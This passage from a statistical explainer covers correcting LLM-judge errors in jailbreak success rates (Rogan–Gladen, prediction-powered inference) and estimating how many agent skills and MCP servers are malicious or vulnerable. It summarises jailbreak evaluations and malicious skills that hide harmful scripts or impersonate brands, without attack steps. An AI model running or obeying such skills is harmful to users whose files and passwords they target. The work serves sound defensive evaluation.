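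Timm and colleagues describe no such weighting, and their rates are the raw counts divided by each other. Their tables imply that the judge flagged 194 of the 400 responses, of which 188 were real successes, and that 58 of the 206 unflagged ones were successes too. The sensitivity then depends on how often the judge flagged responses in the runs from which the sample came (all reconstructed):

| Share of responses flagged in those runs | Sensitivity | True success rate |
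|---|---|---|
| 48.5%, as in the sample | 76% | 61.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 49% |
| 10% | 28% | 35% |

The calculation is rough because the team also balanced the sample across domains and datasets. But if the judge flagged well under half of the responses in those runs, it missed far more than 23.6% of the successes, and the leaderboard's counts are more conservative than the team suggests.

### From the reported rate back to the true rate

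To correct a judge's results, researchers can reverse the formula for apparent prevalence. With $p$ for the apparent prevalence and $\theta$ for the true success rate, the formula is

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives

$$p = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,\theta + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

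$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false alarms expected if every response were a failure. The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags successes and failures equally often.

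The formula's accuracy depends on the error rates put into it. In the verification-bias example, the judge flags 10% and the true rate is 18.5%. The formula recovers the true rate with the weighted error rates, but gives 5.6% with the raw ones, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 10%.

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* provides a real example. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) tests an attack on Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts speech. The judge counted 76.7% of 520 responses as jailbroken. A person labelled 120 responses, and the judge had flagged 2 of the 21 failures and missed 13 of the 99 successes. The corrected rate is

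$$\frac{0.767 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095 - 0.131} = 0.868$$

so the judge had understated the attack by about ten points.

Correcting for judge error usually changes a success rate most, in relative terms, when success is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports raw and corrected rates side by side for a judge that decides whether two reviews of a scientific paper make the same criticism. With the judge's sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%, a raw rate of 5% becomes 2.1%, while a raw rate of 20% stays at 20% (reconstructed).

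#### Two equally vulnerable systems

Comparisons need separate error rates for each system. The two equally vulnerable systems that Chouldechova and colleagues imagine, which score 46% and 60%, show why. Since the judge is 80% accurate on both, only one pair of error rates fits each result (reconstructed):

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Specificity | 84% | 70% |
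| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 38% | 62% |

Correcting with the average error rates widens a false gap from 14 points to 23. The correction divides both results by the same J, here 0.6, so it enlarges any difference caused by the judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake on other models. Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this can even reverse the ranking of two attacks.

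#### Multiplying by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This gives the share of responses that are both flagged and truly successful. It leaves out successes the judge missed, so even with the right precision it equals the true rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity.

A precision from another dataset causes a bigger error. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier had a sensitivity of 0.974, a specificity of 0.84 and a precision of 0.835, on responses of which 45% were successes. Suppose a team uses the classifier on an attack that succeeds only 5% of the time. It will report

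$$0.974 \times 0.05 + 0.16 \times 0.95 = 0.20$$

Multiplying 20% by 0.835 gives 17%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives (0.2007 − 0.16) / 0.814, or 5%. Multiplying by 0.835 overstates the rate because the classifier's precision on the new attack is only 24%.

Mu's results show the same effect on real data. The reconstructed precision of JADES fell from about 95% on one dataset to 87% on the other, where successes were rarer, even though its false-positive rate also fell. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured precision on responses from its own attacks, which avoids this problem but does not account for successes the judge missed.

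### How uncertain a corrected rate is

The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the error rates come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. People have labelled $m_1$ true successes and $m_0$ true failures, and the judge alone has labelled $n$ responses. Their full interval adds small adjustments that make it more reliable when labels are few.

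Suppose the team in the last example ran the classifier on 10,000 responses and estimated the classifier's error rates from Gao's 596 labels, about 270 successes and 326 failures. An interval that ignored judge error would run from 19.3% to 20.9%, far above the true 5%. The corrected interval would run from 0.3% to 9.7%. About 96% of the corrected estimate's variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, which is estimated from the 326 failures, so running the classifier on a million responses would hardly narrow the interval.

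More labelled failures would help. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio of labelled failures to labelled successes is about

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

With 20% flagged and these error rates, the ratio is about ten to one. Splitting the same 596 labels at that ratio would narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 8.7%. Nobody knows which responses are failures until they are labelled, so the researchers suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten of each kind. A team that uses the judge's flags to find likely successes or failures then has to apply the weighting described above.

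Sometimes it is better to skip the judge, have people label a random sample of responses, and report the share that succeeded. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a smaller variance than this human-only estimate. Even with unlimited judge labels, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85% on both to reduce the variance at even the most favorable true rate. By the same formula, it needs about 96% when the true rate is 5%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none did better than human labels alone.

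### Prediction-powered inference

A different method gets more out of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's success rate on all the responses, then subtracts the average amount by which the judge overstated success on the labelled ones:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI}} = \hat{p} - (\hat{p}_{\text{lab}} - \bar{y})$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses, $\hat{p}_{\text{lab}}$ is its rate on the labelled ones, and $\bar{y}$ is the rate from human labels on those same labelled responses. If the judge's rate on the labelled responses is 30% and the human rate is 22%, the method subtracts eight percentage points from $\hat{p}$. It does not require estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

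An improved version, PPI++, adjusts how far the estimate relies on the judge:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{lab}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the original method, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels. The data determine the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels in large samples. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is the next most precise, followed by Rogan–Gladen.

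The counts for the audio jailbreak are detailed enough to compare the methods on one real attack. These results are reconstructions that treat the 120 labelled responses and the other 520 as separate random samples:

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 76.7% | 72.9% to 80.1% |
| 120 human labels alone | 82.5% | 74.7% to 88.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 86.8% | 77% to 97% |
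| Prediction-powered inference | 85.9% | 79% to 93% |
| PPI++ | 84.1% | 79% to 90% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it probably excludes the true value. Of the four intervals that allow for judge error, PPI++ gives the narrowest and Rogan–Gladen the widest, which is wider even than the interval from the human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues found larger differences on Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using between 414 and 494 votes for each pair and treating 10% of the votes as the human labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are so wide that they barely narrow down the win rate. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval of about 23 to 26 points,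 narrower than any of these, so the judges, whose J was only between 0.14 and 0.46, added nothing useful.

Rogan–Gladen can correct judge error even when attacks succeed more or less often in the labelled set than in the responses being measured. Lee and colleagues varied the true success rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75% while keeping it at 50% in the responses they wanted to measure. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference became biased. The HarmBench classifier example shows how this bias arises. On a labelled set with 50% successes, the classifier would overstate the success rate by 6.7 points. Subtracting that from the reported 20% gives 13%, although the true rate is 5%.

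PPI++ is therefore the better method when the labels come from a fresh random sample of the responses under study. If the labels are older, only Rogan–Gladen can give a correct estimate, and only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new responses.

### When correction fails

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition. He compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers, and had other language models judge their responses. This table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals:

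| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that clearly excluded the true difference. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. In mathematics, the difference between the two J values could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a false winner. A team therefore can't assume that a shared correction is safe just because its judge's error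 rates on two models don't differ significantly.

Correcting the leaderboard with the existing labels would require assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for every ranked model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only one in the validation set. New labels for each ranked model would be better. Correcting a count of universal jailbreaks would still take more than one formula, because each jailbreak's success rate has to be corrected before it is compared with the 75% threshold. In cyber, for example, a jailbreak flagged on 48 to 53 of the 72 goals currently falls below the threshold but would meet it after a correction for the published miss rate.

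The judge was nearly random on Gemma's biology answers. The interval for J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the data couldn't establish that the judge was better than chance. When J is 0.1, an error of one point in the false-positive rate moves the Rogan–Gladen estimate by up to ten points. Fiedler recommends making weaker claims in such cases instead of looking for a better estimator. PPI++ works better because it gives a useless judge almost no weight, but its precision then depends almost entirely on the number of human labels.

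No formula can correct a judge that flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the apparent prevalence is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero or negative, so the estimate cannot be above zero however many defects there are. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, but the software did not use the notes and failed a conversation only for technical faults, such as a missing reply.

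The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much better founded, because their judge detected many successes on other models. But the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot adjust them either. Testing them requires people to read unflagged responses from these two models, particularly responses to the jailbreaks that worked best on Grok and Gemini, which would give the readers a real chance of finding a success that the judge missed.

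## Agent-skill marketplaces: from 46.8% suspicious to 0.52%

Scanners that check software for AI agents are judges too, and some marketplaces publish their verdicts beside each item. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marketplace labels 46.8% of its agent skills suspicious, and that only 0.52% remain suspicious once the surrounding code is taken into account. The two figures describe different things, so the second does not correct the first.

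An agent skill is a folder of instructions, with optional scripts, that an agent such as Claude Code loads when a task needs it. The main file, SKILL.md, might explain in plain English how to compile an expenses report, and a script might add up the totals. A skill usually runs on the user's own computer with the user's permissions, whereas a custom GPT runs on OpenAI's servers. A malicious skill can therefore read private files or send passwords to an attacker. ClawHub, the marketplace with the 46.8% figure, hosts skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Skills.sh (23%) and SkillsDirectory (6%) list skills that developers keep on the code-sharing site GitHub.

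### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, even if its author meant well. For example, it may install another package without specifying a version, so an attacker who takes over that package can reach the skill's users.

A suspicious skill has something a reviewer should look at. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub marked it suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram and didn't make this clear.

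A skill is malicious if its author intends harm. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a calculator skill whose script gave an attacker control of the user's computer.

Reports often use "suspicious" and "malicious" interchangeably. Holzbauer and colleagues call the 46.8% "suspicious" in the body of their paper and "malicious" in the abstract. ClawHub's own "malicious" verdict is also broad enough to include a browser tool that openly advertises getting past CAPTCHAs, which breaks the marketplace's policy but doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it.

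### 26.1% vulnerable, 5.2% high severity

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. The study dropped duplicates, non-English skills and skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions. It also lost 7,353 skills (17.3%) whose GitHub repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132. A pattern-matching scanner and a set of text classifiers picked out 12,847 candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then helped decide which of these were vulnerable. The study counted 8,126 vulnerable skills, or 26.1% of the 31,132.

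Their definition of "vulnerable" covers malicious code, careless code and anything that could enable harm. Just under half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns, such as packages without a fixed version. Another 1,619 skills, 5.2% of the total, had high-severity patterns. The researchers say these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, which goes too far. One such pattern is downloading a script from the internet and running it, and their examples from real skills include the command that installs Google's own cloud tools. When they reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, 23 showed clear signs of malice, which is 26% of that group and 0.07% of all the skills analysed.

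To validate the detector, two researchers labelled 200 skills and judged 63 of them vulnerable. The detector had flagged 52 of the 63, and 8 of the other 137. Its precision of 86.7% is therefore based on 60 flagged skills, and its recall of 82.5% on 63 vulnerable ones. The published margins of error, 4.7 and 5.3 points, match a calculation that uses all 200 skills as the sample size for both. With the correct sample sizes, the Wilson intervals are 76% to 93% for precision and 71% to 90% for recall.

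The researchers applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, which raised the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5% because the detector's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. They give an interval of 23.1% to 30.2%. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a wider one, about 21% to 31% (reconstructed). None of this validates the 5.2%, because the labellers recorded only whether and how a skill was vulnerable, not whether its author meant harm.

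### Skills that disappear before anyone tests them

Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that malicious skills were overrepresented among the 7,353 deleted ones. This is plausible, since the marketplaces removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported to them a few months later.

Deletions can distort the estimate for a rare property far more than for a common one. If half of the deleted skills were vulnerable, including them would raise the overall vulnerability rate from 26.1% to 30.7%. If 0.2% of the surviving skills and 2% of the deleted ones were malicious, including the deleted skills would nearly triple the malicious rate, from 0.2% to 0.54%.

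Many skills disappear for mundane reasons. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 marketplace entries that pointed to skills no longer in their repositories, which they attribute to developers reorganizing their files. A researcher who arrives after a skill is gone can't tell whether it disappeared in a reorganization or was removed as malware.

Repeated crawls with saved copies help track skills that disappear. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, combined a June crawl of ClawHub with archived records and counted 33,399 skills that had been listed by 20 March. Only 31,031 were still there in June, so at least 7% had disappeared within about three months (reconstructed).

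### Five scanners and 27,111 skills

Holzbauer and colleagues assembled 238,180 distinct skills from the three marketplaces and GitHub. For 27,111 skills on Skills.sh, they had results from five scanners. The share that counts as bad depends almost entirely on how many scanners have to agree (reconstructed from the published counts):

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of 27,111 |
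|---|---|---|
| At least one | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least two | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least four | 201 | 0.7% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% |

For 6,032 of the 8,402, only one scanner raised a flag. Counting repositories instead of skills raises the rate again. Across the larger set of Skills.sh skills with at least one scan, 19.3% had an alert, but 45.9% of repositories had at least one skill with an alert. This is the any-of-$K$ effect from the jailbreak comparisons, with skills in place of attempts. It makes big, popular repositories look the worst.

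### Where the 0.52% comes from

The researchers then asked whether an alert still looked worrying when viewed alongside the rest of the project. They started with skills that Cisco's scanner had rated high or critical and that their own GPT-5.3-based analyser had also scored as risky. They excluded every ClawHub skill because ClawHub hosts its skills itself, leaving no GitHub project for comparison. From the rest they drew 3,000 pairs of a skill and a repository that contained it, and managed to copy the repository for 2,887. They judged 15 of those pairs suspicious, or 0.52%.

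The 0.52% is therefore a share of unusually strong alerts, those raised by both scanners. If the context check made no mistakes, it would be the precision of such alerts. The 46.8% is an apparent prevalence on ClawHub, and the sample behind the 0.52% included no ClawHub skills. Converting 0.52% into a share of all skills would require multiplying it by the fraction of skills that both scanners flagged, then adding the fraction that are malicious but that at least one scanner missed, which nobody has measured.

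The 15 also depend on a peculiar rule, which counted a pair as suspicious when the skill fitted its repository but the repository itself looked bad and wasn't a security tool. To judge fit, a language model read up to 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's README, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files. Its rating makes up 70% of a "repository-context score", and the other 30% comes from the project's age, size, activity and popularity. A low score is supposed to mean that the project does little to explain the skill, but it didn't make a pair suspicious. Adding the 121 pairs that scored below 40 would raise the suspicious share to between 4.2% and 4.7%.

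To validate the method, two people inspected 20 random repositories from the flagged set. Two of the repositories were no longer available, and both reviewers judged the other 18 benign. By the same reasoning as for repeated refusals, finding no malicious cases in 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. The reviewers found no malicious repositories, so the inspection also can't show whether the method would recognise one.

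Checking whether a skill fits its repository is a good way to rule out one kind of false alarm. A skill for deploying websites has an obvious reason to read cloud passwords if its repository is a website deployment project. But an attacker writes both the skill and the repository. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, 54% came from a single actor, who used templates that impersonated known brands, and 73% did things their documentation didn't reveal. A model that reads only a few hundred lines may miss the harmful one, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attacker could get through.

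A safe repository can also become unsafe later. The team found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose addresses a stranger could have taken over.

### Three scanners on ClawHub

Koc and colleagues published results from three scanners for 67,453 ClawHub skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal checks the bundled files with about 70 antivirus engines. Static analysis searches the files and instructions for dangerous patterns. SkillSpector uses a language model, among other methods, to assess what the instructions would allow an agent to do.

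At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those scanned. The researchers conclude that no single scanner should decide whether to block a skill, and that the scanners disagree because they do different jobs, not because they are faulty. Their employers, the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, have a stake in this conclusion because the foundation runs the registry and NVIDIA makes SkillSpector. Still, the researchers released the data, so their conclusion can be checked against the counts.

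The counts suggest less disagreement than the headline does. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for static analysis. It flagged 91% of the skills that received only one flag. It also flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis did (reconstructed). Of the skills flagged by SkillSpector or static analysis, only 10.4% were flagged by both, but that share couldn't have exceeded 13.5% because their totals were so unequal.

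A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, combines the scanner results with other information to give the marketplace's final verdict on each skill. It labelled 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. Koc and colleagues call these verdicts silver-standard labels, meaning automatic labels that are useful in bulk but that people haven't checked. They can't serve as ground truth for the scanners, because the model's input included the scanners' results. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills labelled malicious, but that 73% isn't its sensitivity, because its flags influenced the verdicts.

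The share of skills flagged by one scanner on one marketplace can change greatly within months. Holzbauer and colleagues collected their data around March and found that VirusTotal failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. By the end of May, it flagged 8.0% of the skills that had a result. The marketplace had grown fourfold in between, and the rules for turning antivirus results into a pass or fail may also have changed.

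### Why most alarms about a rare property are false

Estimating how often an alarm is right requires knowing what share of skills are malicious. The best available figure comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who collected 98,380 skills in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 candidates, then ran each one in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait. Of these, 762 did something worrying. Two of the researchers examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection.

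This is a minimum, because the other 94,093 skills never ran and each test lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers re-examined 413 of the rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, all the rejected candidates together would include about 80 more attacks. Another 93.2% of those re-examined contained triggers that hadn't fired in time. If every such trigger concealed an attack, the malicious share would be above 4%.

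With $\pi$ for the true prevalence, a scanner's precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured error rates on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 33 of the benign ones. Their own system, which also runs each skill in a restricted environment, caught 68 and wrongly flagged 5. This table applies those rates to a marketplace of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, and adds an imaginary scanner that is right 99% of the time on both kinds:

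| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 160 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 146 | 54,912 | 0.3% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 136 | 8,320 | 1.6% |
| Imaginary, 99% accurate | 158 | 998 | 14% |

In the test itself, Cisco's precision was 69%, because more than half of the skills there were malicious. On the marketplace, even the imaginary scanner is wrong about six alarms in seven, because it scans 99,840 harmless skills and only 160 malicious ones. It is still useful for deciding which skills to review first, since a skill it flags is 86 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. But it flags 1.2% of all skills, which is more than seven times the true prevalence.

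The scanner's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.16%, roughly equal to the prevalence, for half of its alarms to be real. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take about 1,900 benign skills with no false alarms. Truong-Le and colleagues had 60 benign skills, and many of their benign skills came from a public list that nobody had checked for security.

Published error rates also vary widely for the same scanner. Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in that test, but only 10 of 65 (15%) in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026). In Wang, Liu and colleagues' *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), it caught 2.5%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The threshold explains some of the gap. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert, while Wang and colleagues counted only high or critical ones and gave the scanner only the main instruction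 text. On Skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that the scanner failed 14% of skills, so its false-positive rate there can't have been anywhere near 55%. The first row of the table therefore probably exaggerates the false alarms.

Detectors that learn from examples have a related problem. The best one Wang and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 9% of benign skills when the test skills came from the same sources as its training data, and 62% when they came from new sources.

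### Estimating accuracy without a reference label

Without trustworthy labels, it might still be possible to estimate the scanners' accuracy from their agreement alone. Koc and colleagues suggest combining the scanners into a single statistical label as a first step. The classic tool for this is a latent-class model, which assumes that every skill belongs to one of two hidden classes, say malicious and harmless, and that the scanners make their mistakes independently within each class.

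Under that assumption, scanners tend to flag the same skills only because the classes differ. If a share $\pi$ of skills is in the malicious class, and $J_i$ is Youden's J for scanner $i$, then the covariance between two scanners' flags is

$$\operatorname{cov}(x_i, x_j) = \pi(1-\pi)\,J_i J_j$$

Three scanners give three of these covariances, three overall flag rates and one count of skills that all three flagged. These seven numbers are just enough to solve for seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities.

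Koc and colleagues publish the count for every combination of flags, so it is possible to try this on ClawHub. The solution is a hidden class containing 38.2% of the skills (all but the last column reconstructed):

| Scanner | Flag rate in the hidden class | Flag rate in the rest | Flag rate among the 206 malicious verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 80% | 29% | 7% |
| Static analysis | 17% | 0.2% | 13% |
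| VirusTotal | 13% | 4% | 73% |

The model reproduces the published counts exactly, but this is not evidence for it, because it has as many unknowns as data points and so leaves no data to test it. Labelling the hidden class "malicious" would give a prevalence of 38.2%, compared with 0.3% in the marketplace's own verdicts. But the class looks much more like the skills marked suspicious, of which SkillSpector flagged 75%, static analysis 12% and VirusTotal 13%.

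The method fails here because the scanners look for different things. A skill can easily have a virus in a bundled file without an instruction that gives an agent too much power, or the reverse. When VirusTotal finds a virus and SkillSpector finds nothing wrong with the instructions, both may be right, but under the model one of them must be wrong. SkillSpector flagged 7% of the skills with malicious verdicts and 33% of those with clean ones, so it would be worse than chance at detecting malice, which it wasn't designed to do.

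The model can also err in the opposite direction, overestimating the accuracy of scanners that make the same mistakes. Static analysis and SkillSpector both read the instructions, so they may share mistakes, as jailbreak judges often do.

With more scanners, researchers can test the assumption that the scanners' errors are unrelated. Five scanners yield 31 independent numbers for 11 unknowns, and a poor fit would show that the errors are related. Even if the fit is good, somebody has to read the skills to find out what the hidden class is.

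### Human labels for 180 skills

Human labels aren't always consistent either. Wang and colleagues merged 13 public collections and excluded 34 skills that were labeled malicious in one source and benign in another. They also didn't count a skill as malicious just because a source had labeled it vulnerable or suspicious, or because ClawHub's automatic verdict was unfavorable.

Xiong and Zhang compared the results of ClawHub's scanners with human labels. They needed skills whose exact files they could still inspect, and of the 61,990 with a result from all three scanners, only 276 matched a copy archived in March. They sampled 180 of these, including 100 that no scanner had flagged, so they could find misses as well as false alarms. Two people with a background in software security labelled each skill without seeing the scanner results, then settled disagreements by discussion.

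They decided that 69 of the 180 skills (38%) had a definite problem that deserved human review. With the results weighted to represent the 276, the scanners' sensitivity ranged from 22% to 61%, so even the best scanner missed nearly two in five of the problem skills.

"Deserves review" is a much lower bar than "malicious", so a marketplace could reasonably mark over a third of its skills suspicious even though very few are designed to cause harm. The 46.8% figure is believable as the share of skills that deserve review, but it almost certainly far overstates the share that are malicious.

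The 276 skills make up less than half a percent of those with complete scanner results, and none had been updated since March, so the sensitivities may not hold for newer skills. If ClawHub kept a copy of the exact files used in every scan, researchers could draw a random sample from the whole marketplace, including skills it has since removed.

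## MCP servers: what to conclude when most of the population cannot be tested

An MCP server is a program that gives AI applications tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. For example, a chatbot can use one to search a calendar or read a folder of invoices. Flaws in the server matter because the model acts on whatever the server returns, and because a poorly written server can expose the user's files and accounts.

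MCP servers are harder to examine than agent skills, which anyone can download and scan. Some servers run only on a company's own machines, some require a password, and many don't start at all.

### From 21,097 listings to 2,818 flags

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for servers whose tools can reach files they have no business reaching. They started with listings from nine registries and lost most of them along the way:

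| Stage | Servers left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in a registry | 21,097 | |
| Open source | 17,919 | 3,178 |
| Runs locally, code available, not a fork or archived | 7,222 | 10,697 |
| Started and listed its tools | 4,806 | 2,416 |
| Code analysis returned a result | 4,292 | 514 |

The analysis, which relies on a language model, flagged 2,818 servers for potential vulnerabilities, or 65.7% of the servers analysed and 13.4% of the catalogue. The 13.4% figure counts the 16,805 listings without a result as if they had passed. The 65.7% figure describes the whole catalogue only if the analysis would have flagged the missing servers at the same rate.

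Without either assumption, the data still set limits. If the analysis would have flagged none of the missing servers, the share for the catalogue is 13.4%. If it would have flagged all of them, the share is 93.0%. With $f$ servers flagged, $n$ analysed and $N$ listed, the share $\theta$ satisfies

$$\frac{f}{N} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{f + (N-n)}{N}$$

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with worst-case bounds like these whenever outcomes are missing. The distance between the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 79.7%. A catalogue ten times as large would not narrow them if the same share were missing. An ordinary 95% interval around the 65.7% runs only from 64.2% to 67.1% because it allows only for sampling error.

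The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but later judged the resulting bounds too wide to be useful. Manski replies, in effect, that wide bounds accurately reflect what the data can establish, and that researchers who want a narrower answer should say which assumption produces it.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

The strongest common assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether a server has a result is unrelated to what the result would be. Under that assumption, the estimate for the whole catalogue would be 65.7%. One reason to doubt it is that start-up rates varied widely by programming language. Among the 7,222 local servers, 86.3% of those written in Python started, compared with 72.7% for Node (JavaScript), 34.2% for C#, 23.5% for Go and 11.9% for Rust. As a result, 97% of the servers that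 started used Node or Python, and 84% came from a single registry.

The missing servers are therefore not a random subset. Their absence could bias the flagged share, since flaws may well vary with programming language. Python servers produced most of the findings about missing path checks, while Node servers produced most of those about faulty path checks. Too few Rust servers started to show whether they are better or worse.

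A weaker assumption is that the servers that started are similar to the others written in the same language. Each Rust server that started would represent 8.4 Rust servers, and each Python server 1.2. Applying these weights requires the share of servers flagged in each language, which Huang and colleagues don't report. The weights also don't account for the 13,875 listings that never reached the start-up test.

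Another approach sorts the missing cases by reason. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) did this for a study of HIV in Malawi. It treated test results lost through careless data collection or a house move as random, and made no such assumption about other losses. For MCP servers, one might treat the 514 that started but produced no analysis result as random, while assuming nothing about those that failed to start. This table shows how much each choice contributes (all reconstructed):

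| Population | Assumption about servers without a result | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| 21,097 listings | None | 13.4% to 93.0% |
| 21,097 listings | The analysis would flag between 40% and 80% | 45% to 77% |
| 21,097 listings | Missing at random | 65.7% |
| 7,222 local open-source servers | None | 39.0% to 79.6% |
| 7,222 local open-source servers | Only the 514 are missing at random | 43.7% to 77.1% |

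*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends this kind of step-by-step reporting, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they believe.

Researchers can also assume that several groups share the same rate, so the true rate must lie within every group's bounds. Suppose the analysis returned a result for every Python and Rust server that started, and flagged 66% of them in each language. The bounds would be 57% to 71% for Python and 8% to 96% for Rust. If the two languages have the same true rate, it lies between 57% and 71%, and the Rust servers don't narrow that range. But equal rates are hard to defend, because the kinds of findings differ between Python and Node.

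The bounds in the last two rows of the table are narrower partly because the estimand has changed. Manski compares changing the estimand in this way to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. The change is legitimate if researchers disclose it, and Huang and colleagues do state that their estimates describe open-source servers that can run locally.

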